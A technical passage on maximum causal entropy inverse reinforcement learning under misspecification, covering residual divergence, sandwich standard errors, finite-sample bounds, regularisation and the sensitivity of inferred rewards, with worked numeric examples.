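where $d_t(s)$ is the probability that the demonstrator is in state $s$ at step $t$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write the objective of *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the observed actions, with the same weighting by the demonstrator's visits. When the demonstrator has no memory, MCE IRL minimises the same loss over a smaller family of policies.

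A state that the demonstrator rarely visits therefore has almost no influence on the fit. Suppose a driver passes one junction on every trip and turns there 10% of the time. On 1% of trips, regardless of what the driver did at the first junction, a road closure leads to a second junction, where the driver turns 90% of the time. The only feature is the number of turns, which averages $0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.109$ per trip. The projection turns with the same probability at both junctions, so this probability is $0.109/1.01 = 10.8\%$.

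The projection is wrong by almost 80 percentage points at the second junction, yet the residual is only 0.017 nats per trip, which most people would take for an excellent fit. The driver might have a strong reason for turning there, such as a steep hill straight ahead, but the fitted weight reflects the ordinary dislike of turning at the first junction.

This weighting makes sense for predicting the same driver on the same roads. It becomes a problem if the fitted policy will spend more time in the rare states than the demonstrator did. A separate feature for turns at the second junction would fix the mismatch in principle, but estimating its weight requires enough trips through the closure.

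The opposite divergence weights states by how often the learner visits them. Ke et al. take advantage of this weighting by asking an expert what to do in those states. Using this divergence would make little difference in this example, because road closures send the learner to the second junction as rarely as they send the driver there.

### Estimating the loss from held-out data

The residual is easy to calculate in the small examples because the demonstrator's probabilities are known. With real data those probabilities are unknown, and the demonstrator's entropy is hard to estimate when there are many possible trajectories. But a researcher can still estimate a lower bound on the residual by comparing the projection with a richer model.

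Let $\rho$ be any other model of the demonstrator's actions, which may depend on history. Write $\rho(\tau)$ and $\pi^*(\tau)$ for the product of the action probabilities that each model gives along a trajectory. In the difference between the two KL divergences, the demonstrator's own log-probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ln \rho(\tau) - \ln \pi^*(\tau)\big] = D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) - D(\pi_D \,\|\, \rho) \le D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

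This is the first step of Dymetman's KL difference identity, and it does not require either model to belong to an exponential family. The left-hand side is the average gain in log-likelihood from using the richer model. It is at most the residual divergence, with equality if $\rho$ predicts the demonstrator perfectly.

The gain can be estimated by fitting both models on some of the trajectories and averaging the difference in log-likelihood over the rest. The two sets must be separate because a flexible model can memorise its training trajectories and show a large gain on them even if the linear reward fits perfectly. The richer model should also give every action nonzero probability, since a single held-out action with probability zero would make the estimated gain minus infinity.

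In the two-choice example, suppose the richer model estimates that the demonstrator picks 1 with probability 85% after a 1 and 25% after a 0, when the true probabilities are 92% and 14%. The expected gain is still 0.299 nats, compared with the true residual of 0.328. With 200 held-out trajectories, the standard error of the gain is about 0.03, so the researcher could be confident that the linear reward misses something.

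A small gain is harder to interpret because it may mean either that the linear reward fits well or that the richer model has missed the same pattern as the linear reward. If the richer model in this example used only the current state, and the state did not record the first pick, its gain would be zero however much data it had. The state-action frequencies of the demonstrator and the projection would also match exactly. Ke et al. prove that the divergence between average state-action frequencies never exceeds the divergence between trajectory distributions, so the frequency divergence also gives only a lower bound.

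Fitting two richer models helps locate the loss. The first can be a classifier that predicts actions from the current state alone, as in the first step of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). The classifier's gain over the projection is a lower bound on the feature part. The second model also takes the history as input. Its additional gain suggests a history part but is not strictly a lower bound on that part, because some of the gain may come from correcting the classifier's errors. This matters less when the classifier is flexible and trained on plenty of data.

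Sampling error in the linear model causes a similar problem. The fitted weights differ from $\theta^*$, so the linear model looks worse than the projection would, which gives the richer model an unfair advantage. Refitting the linear model, but not the richer one, to the held-out trajectories removes this advantage. The best linear fit to those trajectories has at least as high a likelihood on them as the projection does, so the expected gain remains a lower bound on the residual.

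## Estimating the projection from a finite number of demonstrations

With $n$ recorded trajectories, the fitting loop uses the sample's feature averages $\hat\mu$ in place of the demonstrator's true averages $\mu_D$. Its weights $\hat\theta$ therefore differ from the projection's weights $\theta^*$, known as the best-fit weights, and its policy $\hat\pi$ differs from the projection $\pi^*$. By the Pythagorean identity,

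$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) + D(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

More demonstrations shrink only the last term. In the two-choice example with 100 demonstrations, that term averages about 0.01 nats, while the residual divergence is 0.328 nats. The fitted policy is almost as good as the family allows, but the weights can still be quite uncertain.

### From averages to weights

The loop stops when the model's feature averages equal $\hat\mu$. Let $K$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $V_0$ at $\theta^*$. It measures the curvature of the loss, and also how fast the model's averages change with the weights. Near $\theta^*$, the model's averages are approximately $\mu_D + K(\theta - \theta^*)$, so

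$$\hat\theta - \theta^* \approx K^{-1}(\hat\mu - \mu_D).$$

If the trajectories are independent, the covariance matrix of $\hat\mu$ is $\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature totals. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,K^{-1}\,\Sigma\,K^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the *sandwich* covariance. When transitions are deterministic, $K$ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the projection. If the model is correct, $\Sigma$ and $K$ are equal and the formula reduces to $K^{-1}/n$, which standard maximum likelihood software usually reports. If the model is misspecified, $\Sigma$ can differ from $K$, because the projection matches the demonstrator's feature averages but not necessarily its covariances.

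Halbert White developed the general theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982). When the model is misspecified, the estimator still converges to a well-defined limit, but the standard Wald, Lagrange multiplier and likelihood ratio tests are invalid. Vuong extended the theory in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* to models that specify only some variables given others, as a policy specifies actions given states.

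The two-choice example shows how much this can matter. Each pick is 1 with probability 65%, so its variance is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. The projection makes the picks independently, but the demonstrator's picks have a covariance of $0.60 - 0.65^2 = 0.1775$:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2275 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2275 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2275 & 0.1775 \\ 0.1775 & 0.2275 \end{pmatrix}.$$

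With 100 demonstrations, the standard errors are as follows.

| Quantity | Best-fit value | Standard error if the model is assumed true | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either weight | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the weights | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Difference of the weights | 0 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The demonstrator tends to repeat itself, so a sample with too many 1s at the first pick usually has too many at the second. The errors in the two weights then add in their sum and cancel in their difference. A 95% interval for the sum, computed as if the model were true, would contain the best-fit value only about 86% of the time. For the switching demonstrator, which has the same projection, the standard error of the sum is 0.20.

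A researcher can estimate $\Sigma$ from the recorded feature totals, and $K$ by changing each fitted weight slightly and recomputing the model's averages. Trips by the same driver often resemble one another, so the independence assumption needs more care. If the data contain many drivers, the researcher can treat each driver as a single observation. The resulting intervals are for the best-fit weights, which may not describe anyone's preferences.

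### The effective number of weights

The same approximation gives the average cost of sampling error in predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big] \approx \frac{d_*}{2n}, \qquad d_* = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma K^{-1}\big).$$

The number $d_*$ is the *effective dimension*. It equals the number of weights if the model is true and transitions are deterministic, but it can be larger or smaller under misspecification. Suppose two drivers in the small road network choose each trip independently. The model has one weight, but the driver who takes the direct road five times in seven and the two-turn road otherwise has an effective dimension of 1.54. For the driver who never turns twice, it is 0.46. Both drivers have the same best-fit weight, but the number of turns varies more than the model predicts for the first driver and less for the second.

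### Guarantees for a finite sample

These formulas are approximations for large $n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove bounds that hold at a given sample size, under four main assumptions:

- The trajectories are independent, have a fixed number of steps, and come from an environment with known transition probabilities.
- The reward is linear, and the weight vector has length at most $B_\theta$.
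- The feature totals, counted from any step to the end, have length at most $B_\phi$.
- The loss curves in every direction at the best-fit weights, with curvature at least $\lambda > 0$.

These assumptions don't require that a linear reward fit the demonstrator or that the demonstrator visit every state. A redundant feature, such as a count of office arrivals that is always one, violates the last assumption, but the analysis still applies to the remaining directions.

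At a noise level of one, their result with explicit constants is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) + (1+S)\,\varepsilon_n,$$

$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{4\,d_* \ln(2/\delta)}{n} + \frac{32\,B_\phi^2 \ln^2(2/\delta)}{\lambda\, n^2}.$$

Here $S = 4B_\phi B_\theta$ for deterministic transitions, and $S$ is at most that times the number of steps for random ones. The squared error of the weights, measured as $(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top K (\hat\theta - \theta^*)$, is at most $(1+S)^2\varepsilon_n$. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The residual divergence has a coefficient of exactly one. A larger coefficient would not rule out the estimator converging to something worse than the projection. If the norm of the best-fit weights exceeds $B_\theta$, then $\theta^*$ and $\pi^*$ denote the best fit among weights with norm at most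 $B_\theta$.

The proof starts from the same inequality that bounded the cost of stopping the fitting loop early:

$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) - D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) \le (\hat\theta - \theta^*)\cdot(\hat\mu - \mu_D).$$

The error in the averages shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If the weights are bounded, the product shrinks at least that fast. Where the loss is curved, the error in the weights also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the product shrinks like $1/n$. This requires that the curvature not drop to nearly zero between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. The curvature provably can't change by more than a fixed percentage per unit of distance, a property known as pseudo-self-concordance.

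Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave error bounds that shrank at the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate and grew with the square of the number of steps. Guarantees for the weights also required the demonstrator to visit all states often enough. Halving the bound on the excess divergence takes about twice as many demonstrations under the new rate, compared with four times as many under the old one.

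The constants in the theorem's bound are too large for planning a study. In the two-choice example, if the weight vector has length at most 2 and $\delta$ is 5%, the bound on the excess divergence is about 8 nats for 100 demonstrations, while the true average is 0.01. Even predicting the choice with a fair coin gives an excess of only 0.091. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.037 nats and the true average is 0.0001. A second version of the theorem replaces the factor $1+S$ with a small constant, but its proof applies in this example only from about 5,200 demonstrations. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that misspecification doesn't slow the convergence than for calculating error bars, which the sandwich formula does better.

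They also prove a lower bound for any estimator. However close the initial guess of the weights is to the truth, some demonstrator near that guess produces a squared weight error of at least a constant times $d/n$ with probability one half, where $d$ is the number of weights. This bound covers a narrower setting than the upper bounds, because the demonstrator must be exactly soft-optimal for a linear reward. It also applies to the error in the weights, not to the excess divergence of a misspecified fit. It matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, only when transitions are deterministic.

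Vos and Wu (2015), in *Maximum likelihood estimators uniformly minimize distribution variance among distribution unbiased estimators*, show that in an exponential family, maximum likelihood is the least variable unbiased estimator of the projection, even if the true distribution lies outside the family. They measure variance by KL divergence. The result applies to MaxEnt IRL with deterministic transitions, but a biased estimator, such as one that penalizes large weights, could still do better.

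Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly without a reward, also reaches a rate of $d/n$ if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a suitable family with $d$ parameters. The choice between the methods then depends mostly on whether a short list of features describes the demonstrator's rewards better than it describes the demonstrator's action probabilities.

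With a finite sample, the equal-return guarantee holds approximately. The fitted policy matches the sample's feature averages, so under true weights $w$ its expected return differs from the demonstrator's by $w\cdot(\hat\mu - \mu_D)$. If the true reward in the two-choice example is the number of 1s, the standard error of this difference with 100 demonstrations is 0.09, on an expected return of 1.3. It shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$ because the difference is proportional to the error in the averages, not its square.

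### Convexity and its cost

The sample version of the MCE IRL loss is

$$V_0(\theta) - \theta\cdot\hat\mu.$$

The data appear only in the second term, which is linear in the weights, so the loss has the same curvature for every sample. The loss is convex because $V_0$ is convex.

The average log loss of the sample also includes the luck terms $\delta_t$, which have mean zero but usually don't cancel in a finite sample. Each $\delta_t$ is a difference of two convex functions of the weights, so it can curve upward or downward.

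In the earlier two-state example of a nonconvex likelihood, the log loss splits up as follows.

| Weights | MCE IRL loss | Luck term | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 4)$ | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| $(-4, 2)$ | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| $(-1, 3)$, the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |

The MCE IRL loss is lower at the midpoint than at either end, but the luck term is enough higher there to reverse the order.

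Leaving out the luck term makes the minimum easier to find but can make the estimate noisier. For the driver who uses a shortcut on 40% of days and finds it jammed half the time, with jams as the only feature, MCE IRL estimates the weight from the number of jams. Maximum likelihood uses the number of times the driver took the shortcut, which is more informative because whether a jam then occurs gives no information about the driver. With 100 trips, the standard error of the weight is 0.67 for MCE IRL and 0.41 for maximum likelihood.

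The variance of the jam count is 0.16, of which 0.06 comes from the driver's choices and 0.10 from the traffic. The curvature is 0.06, so the effective dimension $d_*$ is $0.16/0.06 = 2.67$ instead of one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the model is true, random transitions always add to the effective dimension of MCE IRL in this way and never to that of maximum likelihood. They leave open whether some method is both as precise as maximum likelihood and reliably computable. In the shortcut example the likelihood is convex, so maximising it is the better choice. In larger problems, one could start from the MCE IRL estimate and then improve the likelihood, though this is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

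### When no finite weights fit

Suppose the demonstrator always chooses 1 at the first pick. The model chooses 1 with probability $e^{\theta_1}/(1+e^{\theta_1})$, which is below one for every finite weight. Raising $\theta_1$ always improves the fit, so the fitting loop never finishes. This happens whenever the feature averages lie on the boundary of what policies can achieve.

Some cases on the boundary are less obvious. If we replace the total number of turns in the small road network with two features, one for a turn at each junction, the three trips have feature totals $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the achievable averages form the triangle with these corners. The weekday-and-weekend driver averages $(2/7, 2/7)$, which lies on the edge between the direct road and the two-turn road. In the fit, the first weight tends to minus infinity and the second to plus infinity, while their sum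 tends to $\ln(2/5) = -0.916$. The policy converges to the driver's own behaviour, with probabilities 5/7, 0 and 2/7, and the residual divergence falls to zero.

*Closures of exponential families* (Csiszár and Matúš, 2005) describes such limits in general. When there are finitely many trajectories, each face of the region of achievable averages (a corner, an edge or a higher-dimensional side) has a smaller exponential family on just the trajectories whose feature totals lie on that face. Adding these smaller families to the original one gives all of its limits. A sample whose average lies on the boundary then has a unique *generalised maximum likelihood estimate*, in the family for the smallest face containing that average.

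*The MaxEnt extension of a quantum Gibbs family, convex geometry and geodesics* (Weis, 2014) states an inequality that explains why the fitted behaviour converges even though the weights don't. Let $R$ be the generalised estimate. At weights $\theta$, the average log-likelihood is below its upper limit by at least $D(R \,\|\, p_\theta)$, so the fitted distribution $p_\theta$ must approach $R$ as the likelihood approaches that limit. According to *Continuity of the Maximum-Entropy Inference* (2012), Čencov had already proved a version in 1972 that is correct for finitely many outcomes but fails for some infinite sets.

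A sample can lie on the boundary even if the demonstrator does not. A driver who turns at a junction on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of never turning there in 100 independent trips. If that happens, the generalised estimate gives turning a probability of zero, so its KL divergence from the real driver is infinite.

Random transitions create a further problem, because sample averages can lie outside the achievable region altogether. Recall the road closure that sends a driver to a second junction on 1% of trips, where the driver turns 90% of the time. Suppose the researcher gives turns at that junction their own feature. Any policy averages between 0 and 0.01 such turns per trip. In 100 trips the possible outcomes are:

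| Turns recorded at the second junction | Probability | What happens to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Tends to minus infinity |
| One | 37% | Tends to plus infinity |
| Two or more | 23% | Tends to plus infinity, and the loss falls without limit |

No sample of 100 trips gives a finite weight, and a sample of 1,000 trips has about a 40% chance of not giving one. The first row is the most misleading because the fitted driver never turns at a junction where the real driver nearly always does, perhaps only because the sample contained no closures. Using the observed frequency of closures instead of the true 1% would keep the averages achievable, but the weights could still be infinite, because the averages of a driver who turned at every recorded closure would still be on the boundary.

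### Penalties as approximate matching

The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, which is equivalent to matching the feature averages approximately instead of exactly (Dudík and Schapire, 2006, *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization*).

An L1 penalty adds $\sum_j b_j|\theta_j|$ to the loss. At the minimum, the slope of the original loss, which is the model's average minus the sample's, must balance the slope of the penalty. The penalty's slope is $\pm b_j$ if the weight is nonzero, and can take any value in between if the weight is zero. So

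$$|\mu_j(\hat\pi) - \hat\mu_j| \le b_j \quad \text{for every feature } j.$$

The fitted policy has the highest causal entropy among those that match each average to within $b_j$. If an average is already within its tolerance when its weight is zero, the weight stays at zero, which is why L1 penalties often remove features from a model.

A squared L2 penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, corresponds to maximising causal entropy minus $\|\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\|^2/(2\alpha)$, which allows any mismatch but penalises its square. Limiting the length of the weight vector to $B_\theta$, as in the finite-sample theorem, corresponds to maximising entropy minus $B_\theta\,\|\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\|$. This penalty is proportional to the mismatch itself, and matching remains exact if the best weights are within the limit.

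Consider a sample in which the first pick is always 1 and the second is 1 in 65% of trajectories:

| Method | First weight | Model's chance of a 1, first pick | Second weight | Model's chance of a 1, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Infinite | 100% | 0.62 | 65% |
| L1 penalty, $b = 0.05$ | 2.94 | 95% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Squared L2 penalty, $\alpha = 0.02$ | 2.82 | 94% | 0.57 | 64% |
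| Weight vector no longer than 3 | 2.94 | 95% | 0.58 | 64% |

All three remedies make the first weight finite, but its value mostly reflects the penalty. If a researcher doubled the number of demonstrations and still saw only 1s, the weight would stay the same unless the penalty also changed. The L1 penalty has the largest effect on the second pick because it allows the same mismatch for both picks.

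Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization and an Application to Species Distribution Modeling*, argue for approximate matching even when exact matching is possible. Sample averages almost never equal the true ones, so exact matching almost always excludes the true distribution. Tolerances about as large as the sampling error avoid this. An average of 65% from 100 demonstrations has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so a tolerance of $b = 0.05$ is a sensible order of magnitude for the second pick.

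Their application was mapping where bird species live from records of sightings, often a hundred or fewer per species. They sometimes used features that indicate whether a variable such as temperature exceeds a threshold, with one feature for every possible threshold. Exact matching then gives zero probability to any temperature at which nobody recorded the bird. With L1 penalties and $k$ features between 0 and 1, they prove that the log loss exceeds that of the best member of the family by at most an amount of order

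$$\|\theta^*\|_1 \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}.$$

This guarantee also allows misspecification. Its error bound shrinks more slowly with $n$, but it requires no lower limit on the curvature and grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. This makes it more relevant to a researcher with hundreds of candidate features and few trajectories. The guarantee covers distributions over a finite set, so it applies to MaxEnt IRL when transitions are deterministic.

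A penalty can also represent a prior belief about the weights. *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference Via Convex Duality* (Altun and Smola, 2006) shows that approximate entropy maximisation is equivalent to finding the most probable weights given the data and a prior. A squared L2 penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero.

Approximate matching weakens the return guarantee. With an L1 penalty, the fitted policy's return under true weights $w$ is within $\sum_j b_j|w_j|$ of the sample's average return. If the penalty stays fixed as the data grow, the estimator converges to a policy slightly different from the projection. Tolerances $b_j$ that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ remove this bias in the limit. A fixed limit on the length of the weight vector causes no such bias if the best-fit weights satisfy it, but a large limit does little to prevent overfitting in small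 samples. If every first pick in the sample is 1, raising the limit from 3 to 10 would increase the model's probability of picking 1 first from 95% to more than 99.99%.

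## What the fitted reward means in a new environment

If a linear reward fits the demonstrator, a single weight vector accounts for its behaviour in every environment. Otherwise, the best-fit weights can differ between environments, and weights from one environment may predict badly in another, even with enough demonstrations for MCE IRL to estimate them to any desired precision.

### Forcing the first pick

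In the two-choice example, suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for a reward that gives 2.14 for repeating the first pick and 0.35 for each pick of 1. If the only features are the two picks, this reward lies outside their span, and the best-fit weight is $+0.62$ for each pick.

Now an experimenter forces the first pick to be 0 and leaves the second free. The old weight predicts a 1 at the second pick 65% of the time, but the demonstrator picks 1 only 14% of the time, because a 1 now earns 0.35 and a 0 earns 2.14. The KL divergence of the demonstrator's choices is 0.55 nats from the old model and 0.28 from a fair coin, so a researcher would predict better by ignoring the old demonstrations and giving 0 and 1 equal probability. An agent that maximises the old reward picks 1 and earns 0.35 instead of 2.14.

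Refitting in the new environment gives a weight of $\ln(1/6) = -1.79$. Other ways of setting the first pick give other weights:

| First pick | Demonstrator's chance of a 1 at the second pick | Best-fit weight on the second pick |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 14% | $-1.79$ |
| Fair coin | 53% | $+0.13$ |
| Demonstrator's own choice | 65% | $+0.62$ |
| Always 1 | 92% | $+2.48$ |

The demonstrator has the same reward and way of choosing in every row. The fitted weight changes because it averages over the situations in which the demonstrator makes the second pick. It changes sign when about 46% of first picks are 1. With a feature for repetition, one set of weights would fit all four rows.

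### Errors that leave the reward intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about the demonstrator's way of choosing still allow a learner to infer the right reward. They treat a *behavioural model* as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The learner assumes a model $f$, but the demonstrator actually follows $g$. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with some reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

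$$f(\hat R) = g(R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward. The model $f$ is *robust* to misspecification with $g$ if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R$, whatever $R$ is. In the strict version, equivalent rewards must rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces.

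By this standard, the causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong noise level. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a positive multiple, or by a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged. Shaping and shifts between outcomes leave soft-optimal behaviour unchanged, and scaling the reward up has the same effect as reducing the noise. For at least some true rewards, any other departure from the model yields a fitted reward that ranks policies differently from the true one.

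The Boltzmann-rational model does better if the inferred reward only has to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. It meets this looser standard for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Soft-optimal demonstrators need not take the best actions most often. In the small road network, a soft-optimal driver with a slight dislike of turns (a weight of $-0.1$) still turns at the first junction 63% of the time, because turning leaves a choice of two roads.

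If no linear reward fits the demonstrator, MCE IRL with those features fails the requirement that $f$ can produce every policy of $g$. The theory therefore classes it as not robust, but doesn't measure how wrong the reward is. An inexact fit also causes failures that the theory rules out when the fit is exact. As Skalse and Abate point out, a reward that ranks policies correctly for one distribution of starting states does so for any other. Forcing the first pick to be 0 only changes the state in which the free part of the trajectory starts. The fitted reward still led to the worse option, because it had never reproduced the demonstrator's policy in that state.

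### How far the inferred reward can be from the true one

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. They first remove any potential shaping and any shifts between outcomes, by taking the smallest reward that differs from the original only in those ways. Then they scale the result to length one. The distance is half the ordinary distance between two rewards standardised like this. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is at distance 0.5 from every other kind. (The paper also describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

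An agent can lose true reward by switching to a policy with higher inferred reward. That loss, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most proportional to the distance.

A model is *$\epsilon$-robust* to a demonstrator if every reward it infers from them is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The causal entropy model is $\epsilon$-robust to exactly those demonstrators who are soft-optimal for a reward within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The demonstrator can therefore pursue a slightly wrong reward, but must do so soft-optimally. Having action probabilities close to those of a soft-optimal policy is not enough.

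This is because any reward that distinguishes between policies can be shrunk until it hardly affects behaviour. The shrunken reward and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, but their soft-optimal policies are both almost uniform. For a single choice between two actions, weights of $+0.02$ and $-0.02$ give the first action probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%. The KL divergence between these policies is 0.0002 nats, while the distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that in every behavioural model where the policy varies continuously with the reward, rewards this far apart can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

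Requiring the whole reward to have a certain size does not help, because the reward could be large if most of it is given for something unavoidable, such as arriving at the office, while the part that affects behaviour is still $\pm 0.02$. With a linear reward, a researcher can avoid this problem by dropping redundant features and ruling out weight vectors close to zero. A small enough change in behaviour then changes the direction of the weights only slightly.

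### Wrong discount factors and transitions

A slightly wrong discount factor can also reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose a driver can go to the office directly, for a reward of 0, or by a detour with two legs. The driver discounts by 0.90 per step and takes the detour 62% of the time, so the detour must be worth 0.5. A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could infer rewards of 0.5 for the first leg and 0 for the second. It could also infer $-90.5$ and $+100$, since

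$$-90.5 + 0.91 \times 100 = 0.5.$$

At the driver's real discount factor, the detour is then worth $-90.5 + 0.90 \times 100 = -0.5$, so the direct road is better under this reward. The same construction works for any two different discount factors, because the rewards of the two legs can be as large as necessary. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent's actions affect what happens next, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible.

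They prove the same for wrong transition probabilities when the reward may depend on the outcome of an action. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid moves straight ahead or diagonally to either side, each with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for any rightward move and $-1$ for any leftward move. Another might give $-1$ for a move straight right and 2 for a rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right and $-1$ for trying to go left, so they can't be distinguished from the agent's behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

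These constructions rely on large rewards that cancel. A short list of features often makes that impossible. For example, if both legs of the detour share one weight, a weight that gives the detour a positive return at one discount factor also does so at the other. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

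The performance of the fitted policy is less fragile than the reward. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider an MCE IRL learner whose demonstrations come from an environment with different transitions. They compare its policy with the one it would have learned from an optimal demonstrator in its own environment. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward, the difference in true return is at most

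$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P_L(s' \mid s,a) - P_E(s' \mid s,a)\big|,$$

where $P_L$ and $P_E$ are the transition probabilities for the learner and the demonstrator. The bound holds because each fitted policy matches its demonstrator's state frequencies, and these cannot differ much if the transitions are similar. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, it tells us something only if the transitions differ by less than about 11 percentage points. It also applies only in the learner's own environment, so it is compatible with a badly wrong reward.

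### A more optimistic result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights, and the error in the behavioural model by its KL divergence from the demonstrator.

Their first result is that, for any environment with continuous actions, any model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, in every state and for every reward, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half its largest possible value. This is true even though each recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely one. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. These changes barely affect the KL divergence, but the likelihood of the data depends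 entirely on the probabilities in those intervals.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, and that seems right. In the construction, the demonstrator is chosen based on the data already observed, and new demonstrations from that demonstrator would mostly fall outside the intervals.

Their main result is positive. Write $\hat\theta$ for the inferred weights and $\theta_0$ for the true ones. Under two assumptions,

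$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta_0\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence per state between the demonstrator and the model when both use the true weights. The first assumption is that a unique weight vector best explains the data under the demonstrator's real way of choosing. The other is *strong log-concavity*: as a function of the weights, the log-probability of every action in every state must curve downwards by at least $c$ in every direction, for the demonstrator and the model alike. This is demanding. It fails in the two-choice example, because the weight on the first pick has no effect on the second.

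For MCE IRL with linear rewards and unlimited data, the Pythagorean identity gives a similar bound without that assumption. Suppose that the soft value $V_0$ has a curvature of at least $\lambda$ between the true weights $\theta_0$ and the best-fit weights $\theta^*$. Then $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0})$ is at least $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta^* - \theta_0\|^2$, and therefore

$$\|\theta^* - \theta_0\|^2 \le \frac{2}{\lambda}\Big[D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}) - D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*)\Big].$$

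The Boltzmann-rational driver, whose true weight is $-0.693$ per turn, provides a check. This driver diverges from the soft-optimal model by 0.019 nats at the true weight and by 0.003 nats at the best-fit weight of $-0.955$. The curvature is at least 0.44, so the error in the weight is at most 0.27, and the actual error is 0.26.

Both bounds depend on the divergence at the true weights, which the researcher doesn't know. The residual divergence can't replace it, because a demonstrator who is soft-optimal for the exact opposite of its true weights has a residual of zero.

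For particular biases, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the bias. If the demonstrator's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the model's is $\tilde\gamma$, then $D$ is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The proportionality is reassuring, but the constant is large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is 11 nats per action, while guessing uniformly has an extra loss of at most 1.6.

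They also ran tests in three gridworlds and a version of the Lunar Lander video game. In the gridworlds, 30% of moves did not go as intended, and the only unknown was the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this randomness or discounted future rewards too heavily. In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the error in the reward was small when the divergence was small.

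A test with human data used flights from ten people, who tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate the pooled flights served as the demonstrator. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the assumed model moved step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards this policy. These tests provide good evidence about wrong models of behaviour but none about missing features, because the true reward always belonged to the assumed class and had only one unknown.

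### What the two groups disagree about

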